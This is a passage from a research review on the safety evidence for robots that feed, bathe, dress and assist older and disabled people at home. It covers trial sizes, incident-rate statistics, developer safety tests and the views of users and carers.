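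The robot also has protections that don't depend on the networks being right. If the camera detects a head outside the zone where the user's head should be, perhaps because a carer is standing behind the chair, the robot goes into a safe state. The fork's holder has a weak point designed to break under excessive force, leaving only the fork tip in the user's mouth. By default, the robot locates the head once and stops outside the mouth. For people who can't lean forward, it can place food inside the mouth while tracking the head continuously and letting the arm yield.

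Two people with disabilities, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury, ate six meals with the system at home, with few interventions by the researchers. Both were co-authors who had worked with the team since 2022, so they knew the robot far better than a new user would. The meals support combining learned perception with hand-built movement, but provide no evidence about a neural policy steering the fork.

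*WAFFLE* (2025) uses learning to time bites. Wearable sensors pick up the user's cues, and a network predicts whether the robot should proceed. The user controls how readily the robot proceeds by setting the threshold that turns this prediction into a command to go or stop. Two participants with motor impairments tried it on the FEAST robot. The network can only start or halt a movement that something else has planned, so a wrong prediction affects when the food arrives, not where it goes.

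Learning has the most to offer feeding robots in picking up food, since a cold chicken nugget behaves differently from a warm one. *SAVOR* (2025) trained a network to estimate how soft, moist and sticky a food is from camera images and force readings. A vision-language model then chooses one of six hand-built skills, such as skewering or scooping. Across ten dishes, the robot picked up 53 per cent of items at the first attempt and 87 per cent within three, compared with 73 per cent within three for an earlier system that relied on food category. The paper reports 82 per cent for an end-to-end network that chose the skill directly, but its counts for each dish add up to 59 of 79 items, or 75 per cent.

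SAVOR's robot made 134 attempts to pick up 69 food items, nearly two per item. The failed attempts happened at the plate while nobody was being fed, so they indicate how much patience a user would need more than how safe the robot is.

*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* describes one of the few trials with older people, in which 11 participants used a language model to give spoken instructions to Obi, a commercial feeding robot. Obi's movements are preprogrammed. Wu and colleagues' user study, with participants in their twenties, also used hand-designed feeding skills. The only evidence on a learned policy that moves a fork into a person's mouth comes from the one person Römer and colleagues fed with their filter in place.

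### Bathing: people in the recordings, a mannequin in the test

Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) write in *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* that earlier bathing robots mostly followed care guidelines or aimed to remove a set share of debris. They place Madan and colleagues' robot, RABBIT, in the first group and note that its designers concentrated on perception. Nobody had recorded in detail how carers wash people.

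They therefore had three clinicians wash six volunteers while wearing gloves with 65 pressure sensors each. The 128 recordings show where each hand touched the body, how hard it pressed, and how it moved. To transfer a recording to a robot, the team mapped the points of contact onto the mannequin's body, then used optimisation rather than a trained policy to calculate arm movements that would reproduce them with a soft artificial hand.

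Replaying the movements without feedback often failed because the mannequin's shape differed slightly from the computer's model of it, so the hand lost contact or pressed too hard. The team then put one of the pressure gloves on the robot and added a rule that moves the hand towards the body until the total pressure matches the recording, and backs it away if the pressure goes over. The rule is easy to understand, and it would also make the hand give way if a person leaned into it, but its target is the pressure that suited somebody else.

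The recordings also include only one of the face and none of the hands, and ethics restrictions ruled out the chest and pelvis. The gloves record all force as if it pressed straight into the skin, so a robot could match the recorded pressure exactly and still drag too hard across the skin.

### When the user steers part of the robot

Giving the user some control can fail to make a learned policy safer, as *Imagining In-distribution States* (Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, 2024) showed. The paper studied partitioned control, in which the user steers some of a robot's movements and the policy controls the rest.

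The robot's policy had learned by reinforcement learning to carry a cup without spilling. Eighteen people, 13 of them aged 18 to 24, watched the robot work and then tried to use it to water flowers. The robot moved the cup along a flower bed while the participant turned its wrist to pour beads, which stood in for water, into five containers. To participants, pouring was a sensible new use of a familiar movement, but it amounted to a spill, which the policy's successful runs had not included. The arm moved erratically, often away from the participant and off its path.

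The team compared this unaltered policy with two alternatives. One stopped the arm's travel whenever the cup was spilling. The other, called IODA, checked whether the robot's state $s$ was unfamiliar. If so, it gave the policy the nearest state from a set $D$ of successful runs:

$$s' = \arg\min_{\tilde s\in D} d(s,\tilde s),$$

where $d$ measures how different two states are. The policy then carried on along the bed as though the cup were upright. IODA poured most evenly and matched people's expectations best, stopping came next, and the unaltered policy came last. Five participants did find a way to exploit the faulty policy, by waiting until the cup was almost at the end and then pouring as the arm retreated, but this took most of them nearly the full minute.

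The result supports Tytarenko's claim about instability with a real arm and real users. It is also relevant to designs such as Assistron, where the user intervenes during contact, because a correction that seems helpful may take the policy into a state it has never encountered. IODA's remedy is riskier near a person than over a flower bed because it hides the true state from the policy. If the policy's input shows an upright cup while the real one is tipped, the robot will keep pouring hot tea into someone's lap. Any force or spill limit would have to use the real sensor readings.

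### Who took part

The table lists the trials with people that used a learned component, and it counts only runs of the method under test. FEAST and WAFFLE used hand-built movements.

| Study | People | Ages | Runs or meals | Participants with disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, dressing | 17 | 19–29 | 425 runs | None reported |
| *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, dressing | 10 | 19–36 | 80 runs | None reported |
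| Hao and colleagues, dressing | 12 | 21–39 | 168 runs | None reported |
| Sun and colleagues, dressing | 9 | Not given | 36 runs | None reported |
| Jenamani and colleagues, feeding | 2 | Not given | 6 meals | Both |
| *WAFFLE*, second study, feeding | 2 | Not given | Not given | Both |

Trials of learned movement hardly ever include disabled participants. Dressing trials tend to draw healthy volunteers because participants have to raise an arm and hold it out for a minute or more, up to 30 times. Lakshmipathy and colleagues explicitly required able-bodied volunteers. It is right to start with people who can pull away and describe what they feel, but frail users need a new trial because a stiff shoulder or a sudden spasm changes the task.

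Older work shows that such trials are feasible. Park and colleagues tested their preprogrammed PR2 robot with people who had motor impairments, and in roughly 2,000 feedings with able-bodied people.

### What zero injuries would prove

The dressing studies report coverage and comfort rather than injuries. Suppose that nobody came to harm in Sun and colleagues' 252 runs. The earlier calculation for failure-free hours also works for separate runs. If each run independently carries the same chance $p$ of harm, the largest $p$ compatible with $n$ harmless runs, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

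$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 252 runs it gives 3/252, or about 1.2 per cent. Someone who has two sleeves put on every morning goes through 730 sleeves a year, and at that rate the robot would hurt them about nine times. The true rate may be far lower, but these runs can't show that it is.

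The 1.2 per cent limit is too low for the new policy, because most of the 252 runs used other methods. The new policy's own 36 runs are consistent with a rate of up to 8 per cent. Pooling every run in the four dressing studies, including comparison methods and data collection, gives about 1,700 runs and a limit near 0.2 per cent, but that figure describes a mixture of policies that nobody would deploy together. Showing that harm is rarer than one in 10,000 sleeves would require 30,000 injury-free runs of a single unchanged policy.

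The runs are not independent either. Nine people contributed 28 runs each, and a person whose skin bruises easily is at risk in all 28. A standard correction divides the number of runs by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per person and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's runs are. With $m=28$ and an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.1, the 252 runs carry about as much information as 68 independent runs, and the limit rises to 4.4 per cent. If harm depended entirely on the person, the effective sample size would be nine, and as many as 28 per cent of similar people could be vulnerable.

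Corrections of this kind do not extend the result to people unlike the volunteers. The runs also used force or momentum limits and had researchers present, so a record without incidents would be evidence that the whole setup was safe, not that the policy would be safe on its own.

Researchers could learn more from the same number of volunteers by reporting near misses, such as how often a force stop ended a run, a participant asked to stop or a researcher stepped in. These events are common enough to measure. If an 18-newton force stop had ended 10 of 168 runs, for example, the rate would lie between about 3 and 11 per cent, and a team could see whether the next version of the policy lowered it.

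## Home use, incident reports and the views of users and carers

Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash in 2012. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, cares for him. Several times a day, a wheeled robot they call Robbie rolls into their living room in New Hampshire and asks whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it plays a workout video on its screen. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, reports that the robot also reminds him to eat, drink, wash and take his medicine. Brenda used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave him alone for long, but she now goes out to buy them herself.

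Robbie is a Stretch 4, a slim robot from Hello Robot with a single gripper. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs it. The gripper can hold out a bottle for someone to drink through a straw, but Robbie's programmed care protocol consists of prompts. The washing prompts, for example, start only after Brian enters the bathroom. O'Brien doesn't mention any accidents or a neural policy that moves the arm.

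The robot affects Brian's risks indirectly, because Brenda relies on it when she leaves him at home. She told O'Brien that she can go out to play mahjong because "Robbie's gonna take care of him", but the robot can't lift him if he falls. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a care home usually has staff on site, while someone in a private home may wait a long time between visits. A fault that takes a nurse two minutes to deal with in a care home could leave Brian alone with a stalled robot all afternoon.

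The couple's robot is part of a project that placed robots with five families for about six months each, according to *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025). One family wanted an alarm because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. A missed alarm could lead to another fracture. The researchers describe the robots as fully autonomous, but also as research prototypes that graduate students maintain. They plan to run a randomised trial next.

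*機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, cautions that one contented household is weak evidence of benefit. It adds that Hello Robot lists the Stretch 4 at $29,950 but doesn't yet sell it to individuals for home use. Households can get one only through small trials with engineers and occupational therapists.

Other autonomous robots for people with dementia also do not touch the user. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) left a social robot with nine people for a week to lead daily sessions of mental exercises. The participants completed nearly half of the sessions, and relatives often had to help start a session.

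### Ten meals at Jonathan Ko's house

Feeding robots come closer to the person, and two research teams have published detailed logs of their use in homes. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a five-day trial of a robot arm in the home of Jonathan Ko, a co-author with quadriplegia who helped to design the system. He fed himself ten meals with it, some in bed and some in his wheelchair.

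The robot steered its fork without a neural policy. It used a rule that learned from experience to choose among seven ways of skewering food. A face detector then located Ko's mouth, and the fork moved towards it in a straight line.

The robot's vision still made mistakes in the home. Light reflecting off Ko's forehead made the detector find faces where there were none, until a carer put a cap on his head. In some lighting, the detector was so unreliable that Ko steered the fork himself instead of letting it approach by itself, because he didn't want it "nearing my eyes". To make this less tiring, he changed the arm's resting position so that turning one joint brought the fork straight to his mouth. In six of the ten meals, the robot delivered at least 80 per cent of the bites on its own.

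Fixed safety limits still protected him while the vision system was failing. The controllers stopped the arm if the force exceeded 1 newton on the way to the face, far below the Mainz median pain threshold of 15 newtons at the chewing muscle. A separate program checked 60 times a second that the force sensor and stop button were connected, and the arm stopped if it received no all-clear for half a second. At 10 cm per second, the arm could travel 5 cm in that time, so the force limit was the more important protection near the mouth.

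Some problems came from the hardware. Transport had damaged a screw hole in the camera's housing, which shifted the camera slightly. Nanavati and colleagues calculate that an error of 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, could put the fork 5 mm off centre and make food roll away. An investigator who didn't inspect the housing might have blamed the vision network. Ko told the University of Washington (2025) that a heavy robot might tilt the table it stands on.

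In the home trial of the FEAST system, Jenamani and colleagues recorded 18 interventions by researchers over six meals.

| Cause | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Hardware, mostly a damaged marker on a mug handle | 7 |
| Web interface, nearly always a network fault that blocked commands | 8 |
| The robot's skills | 2 |
| Personal settings | 1 |

The robot delivered 70 of 76 bites. When it did not detect a failed delivery, the arm went back to the plate for more food with the last piece still on the fork. The users worked around this by telling it to skewer an empty part of the plate. In another fault, a camera program mistook one user's forward lean for a nod, the signal that the user had finished, and the robot took the drink away too soon.

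A network fault that blocks a request for more ketchup could also block a request to stop. A stop button therefore needs its own connection to the robot, which Ko's had.

### When the user steers

In the other home studies, the user controls much of the robot's movement. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-day study with a 39-year-old man who has no usable movement in his hands. He wore a sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. When he tried to move a wrist, the electrodes picked up faint muscle signals, and a neural network classified them as one of a few gestures. Each gesture moved part of a Stretch 3 robot. He used it to drink, wipe his face, scratch his shoulder and photograph his aquarium.

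The network could move the robot by mistake if it misread a muscle signal. To prevent this, the program acted only when at least 6 of the last 11 readings agreed. Together with some smoothing, this cut the right hand's false commands from 8.3 to 0.5 per cent in tests, but added a delay of about 0.24 to 0.44 seconds. If stopping takes equally long, an arm moving at 10 cm per second travels another 2 to 4 cm after the user relaxes. The sleeves also shifted during the day, so the signals no longer matched the training data, and the researchers typically had to retrain the network twice a day.

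The wheels had an automatic brake. A laser scanner measured the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle, and the program multiplied the driving speed by

$$\mu = \frac{d-d_{\text{offset}}}{d_{\text{slow}}},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here $d_{\text{offset}}$ is the distance from the scanner to the robot's edge, and $d_{\text{slow}}$ is the distance over which the robot slows down. If $d_{\text{slow}}$ were 30 cm, an obstacle 15 cm from the robot's edge would halve its speed.

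The arm had no such protection. The user watched it on camera, a researcher stood nearby, and the motors stopped if they met too much resistance. At one point, the arm and wrist touched his torso because of a steering error. He was not hurt, but an earlier injury has left him with no feeling in much of his body, so he might not have felt the arm pressing on him. The physical stop button was on the robot's head, where a carer could press it but he could not.

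*Independence in the Home* (2023) describes an earlier, week-long study of the same kind. A man named Henry, apparently the Henry Evans of the Georgia Tech feeding trials, steered a mobile robot to feed himself, scratch an itch and put on lotion. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) tested a four-legged robot in a home. The robot moved into position automatically for tasks such as fetching an apple, and the user steered it by remote control to pour water and plug in a wheelchair.

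| Study | What moved the robot | Time at home | Problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanborn, prompts for people with dementia | Programmed routines triggered by sensors and time | About 6 months per family, 5 families | One user found a reminder intrusive |
| Nanavati and colleagues, feeding | Programmed movements, sometimes the user | 5 days, 1 person | False face detections, missed food |
| Jenamani and colleagues, feeding | Programmed movements | 5 days, 2 people | 18 interventions |
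| Yang and colleagues, household tasks | The user, with some automatic help | 12 days, 1 person | The arm touched the user's torso |

None of these studies used a neural policy to control physical contact, so they can't confirm or refute Tytarenko's claim that such policies become unstable in unfamiliar situations. They do show that unfamiliar situations arise in homes within days, and that networks used only for vision or for reading muscle signals already fail in them. A policy that computed its movements directly from camera images would have been exposed to the same reflections on Ko's forehead, and he would have had no separate face detector to bypass.

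A longer record of home use may come soon. According to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, one of FEAST's designers, told a conference in October about a feeding robot that had spent a month in a home.

### Injuries without a denominator

Calculating an injury rate requires the number of injuries and the hours of use. Home studies record both, but they cover few hours. Nanavati and colleagues report more than 15 hours of feeding. If nobody was injured in 15 hours, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the injury rate at 3/15 per hour, or one injury every five hours.

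Incident databases cover far more use, but they don't record how much. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions of medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Reporting is voluntary for patients and relatives, so many bruises at home never reach the database. One serious accident may also produce several reports.

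Suppose that a database holds $R$ reports of injury about a device, that $N$ devices are in use for $h$ hours each, and that a fraction $r$ of injuries leads to a report. The injury rate per hour is then

$$\lambda = \frac{R}{r\,N\,h}.$$

The database supplies only the number of reports, $R$. If there are four reports and 1,000 devices are each used for 500 hours, the rate is 0.8 injuries per 100,000 hours if every injury is reported, and 8 if only one in ten is. If the hours of use are also uncertain by a factor of five, the highest possible rate is 50 times the lowest.

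Powered exoskeletons and rehabilitation robots are the nearest comparison for a lifting robot because they also apply force to the body for minutes at a time. They are a poor comparison for a feeding robot, where the danger is a hard object near the eyes and airway. This reporting system covers a household robot only if its maker sells it as a medical device.

Minor events can be easy to miss even in careful studies. Yang and colleagues report in their main text that "no safety-critical collisions occurred", and describe the contact with the man's torso in the supplement, as an example of the motor limits at work. Both statements can be true, but anyone who counted incidents from the main text would find none, and engineers need to know about near misses like this one. Park and colleagues summarise three days at Henry Evans's home as 70 feedings without an anomaly. Calculating a failure rate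 would also require the number of feedings with an anomaly.

Humanoids will make the counts even harder to interpret. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, put worldwide shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. Accident reports could therefore rise more than thirtyfold with no change in the danger per robot. Most of those machines may be in factories or laboratories. Eide and Holt note that 1X Technologies is now shipping NEO, a two-legged robot for the home. However, shipment figures don't measure how long a robot spends near people or how often a person steers it remotely.

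O'Brien names the most obvious hazard, that a humanoid may trip and fall on someone who can't move away. If a 30 kg robot with its centre of mass 80 cm above the floor topples, it releases about 235 joules. Only part of that energy would go into the person, but even a thousandth of it would exceed the energy budget of 0.028 joules worked out earlier for a clamped face. A limit on how hard the robot's hand may press would not protect the person in such a fall.

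Interventions happen more often than injuries, so researchers can study them much sooner. In Nanavati and colleagues' other study, six people with motor impairments ate one meal each in a cafeteria, office or conference room. Researchers intervened 24 times in about five hours, and the users solved another 47 problems themselves. Two participants accounted for 17 of the 24 interventions, so an average would hide how much better the robot suited some people than others.

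Eide and Holt propose that a robot must complete at least 400 supervised hours, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it may work in an institution. The feeding robot needed about 480 interventions per 100 hours. This comparison is harsh on the feeding robot because the proposal counts only interventions caused by the robot's behaviour and applies to work without physical assistance. They would require live supervision for physical assistance anyway.

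Eide and Holt's threshold of at most one intervention in 400 hours is also weaker than it looks. A robot that needed intervention at twice the permitted rate would average two in that time, but would still have a 41 per cent chance of passing, since $e^{-2}(1+2)=0.41$. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the figures.

### What a developer's safety test covers

Developers' safety tests provide another kind of evidence. According to Eide and Holt, Google DeepMind released its robot model Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026 with a safety test called ASIMOV-Agentic. This test builds on ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. In the first, an AI model estimates from a description or picture how badly someone could get hurt. In the second, it has to stay within the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. The third tests whether the model detects a danger developing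 in a video.

These are useful abilities for a care robot. A model that fails to identify a hot drink as dangerous near someone with a tremor should not plan that person's breakfast. But the tests examine the model's judgement, and Eide and Holt note that the tests omit sensor errors, inaccurate motors and disturbances that build up during real movement. The tests also don't cover a shift of several hours. A model could correctly answer that an 85-year-old's skin tears easily while the arm it controls drags a washcloth too hard. A tester needs a force sensor and an artificial limb with fragile skin to detect that.

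Eide and Holt also report that smaller models, which can run on the robot, scored lower than large models run in data centres. A larger model may assess danger more accurately, but a home robot loses access to it when the network fails, as happened repeatedly during FEAST's meals. A sensible design would keep the force limits and the stop function on the robot and treat the remote model's assessments as an extra safeguard.

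In one of Eide and Holt's test cases, a care home resident asks the robot for insulin, and the robot should refuse and call a nurse. In the Marquis home, the robot would have to call someone who might be out buying groceries.

### Older people fear the touch that carers need help with

Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea surveyed 104 people aged 65 or over and 115 nursing home workers in 2026. The Korea Daily reports that the older people most wanted help with emergencies and safety, such as checks while they use the bathroom. Their most common worry was that a robot would be hard to use (41.3 per cent), followed by robots touching their bodies (31.7 per cent) and fewer visits from people (29.8 per cent).

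The workers most needed help with moving people, for example from bed to wheelchair, which they rated as their heaviest burden. This task involves the most bodily contact. The two answers don't strictly conflict, because the older respondents lived in the community and many may never have needed lifting. With 104 respondents, the share worried about touch could also be anywhere from about 23 to 41 per cent. Still, a nursing home that bought robots on its workers' advice alone might choose the kind that many residents would like least.

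People who depend on help with eating gave more specific answers. Jenamani and colleagues interviewed 21 care recipients, who watched videos of a feeding robot and discussed what they would need from it. The three themes were that the robot should adapt to them, that they should be able to understand it, and that it should be safe. One participant said that if they turned to look at something, the robot should not try to feed them in that position. This requirement concerns timing and attention, so it can't be expressed as a force limit. The 19 people recruited from outside the team were 20 to 62 years old, so the interviews include hardly anyone of the age the Korean survey covered.

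People who ate with the robots valued control. In Nanavati and colleagues' study, users rated the robot above their carers for control and independence. Ko called it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself, even though it took three times as long. He and four of the five outside participants agreed that they were confident of staying safe. By contrast, Sanborn describes a man in the dementia project who had asked for a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes, but later felt that the reminder undermined his independence.

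Carers judged the robots partly by the work they created. One of Ko's carers gained time to do laundry while he ate, but thought the robot restricted his diet too much. Ko expected his carers to offer to feed him themselves if setting up the robot took too long, which he thought would be reasonable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms per day, the time it takes to recover from faults, and staff workload. Staff may switch off a robot that does badly on these measures, in which case its safety features no longer protect anyone.

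### Do explanations make anyone safer?

The feeding trials also show what users want explained. During FEAST's six meals, the two users asked the researchers 20 questions. They often forgot which gesture the robot was waiting for. One of them could not look at the tablet while a wiping tool was at his mouth, and suggested asking aloud, "Hey robot, what am I supposed to do right now?" He needed to know what the robot was waiting for and what it would do next, which neither a list of internal features nor a reason for the last movement would have told him.

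A user asked FEAST to wait for a button press at the end of each sip, but the language model wrongly applied the change to the fork and the wiping cloth as well. The user discovered the error by asking the robot how a transfer would end, and corrected it after several attempts. This is good evidence that a user can find a wrong setting by asking, but it is a single case without a comparison group. The robot's answers also came from a language model, and Jenamani and colleagues warn that it can make mistakes in them too. A display that read the settings directly from the behaviour tree would avoid that risk.

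Explanations can also raise trust without improving anyone's judgement, so a trial has to measure the two separately. In an invented example, a robot delivers 100 spoonfuls, five of which are going wrong, and the user can stop any of the 100.

| What the user receives | Bad spoonfuls stopped, of 5 | Good spoonfuls stopped, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3 | 10 |
| An explanation that only reassures | 1 | 3 |
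| An explanation that reveals faults | 4 | 5 |

Both explanations make the meal smoother, and users might rate both highly, but four bad spoonfuls get through with the reassuring one instead of two. A questionnaire about trust would not reveal this difference. The danger is real because the language model in MIND explained failures fluently but usually misidentified their type.

Georgia Tech researchers plan a study that comes closer to measuring judgement. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, people who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms household tasks. They will be able to preview the learned movements in augmented reality, which overlays a virtual robot on the real room, or watch the real robot perform them. The researchers will then compare how well each person thinks the robot did with how well it actually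 did:

$$\text{gap} = |\,\text{actual performance} - \text{perceived performance}\,|.$$

This is a better measure than trust, but it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If the robot completes 60 per cent of a task, a carer who believes it completes 90 per cent and one who believes it completes 30 per cent both have a gap of 30 points, although the first is more likely to leave the room.

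The planned comparison also can't show whether the previews help, because both groups receive them and differ only in their training beforehand. To test the previews, the researchers would need a group without them. A test of safety would need to include some movements that go wrong and record whether people stop them in time. The researchers could do this with a mannequin in the chair and the carer at the stop button.
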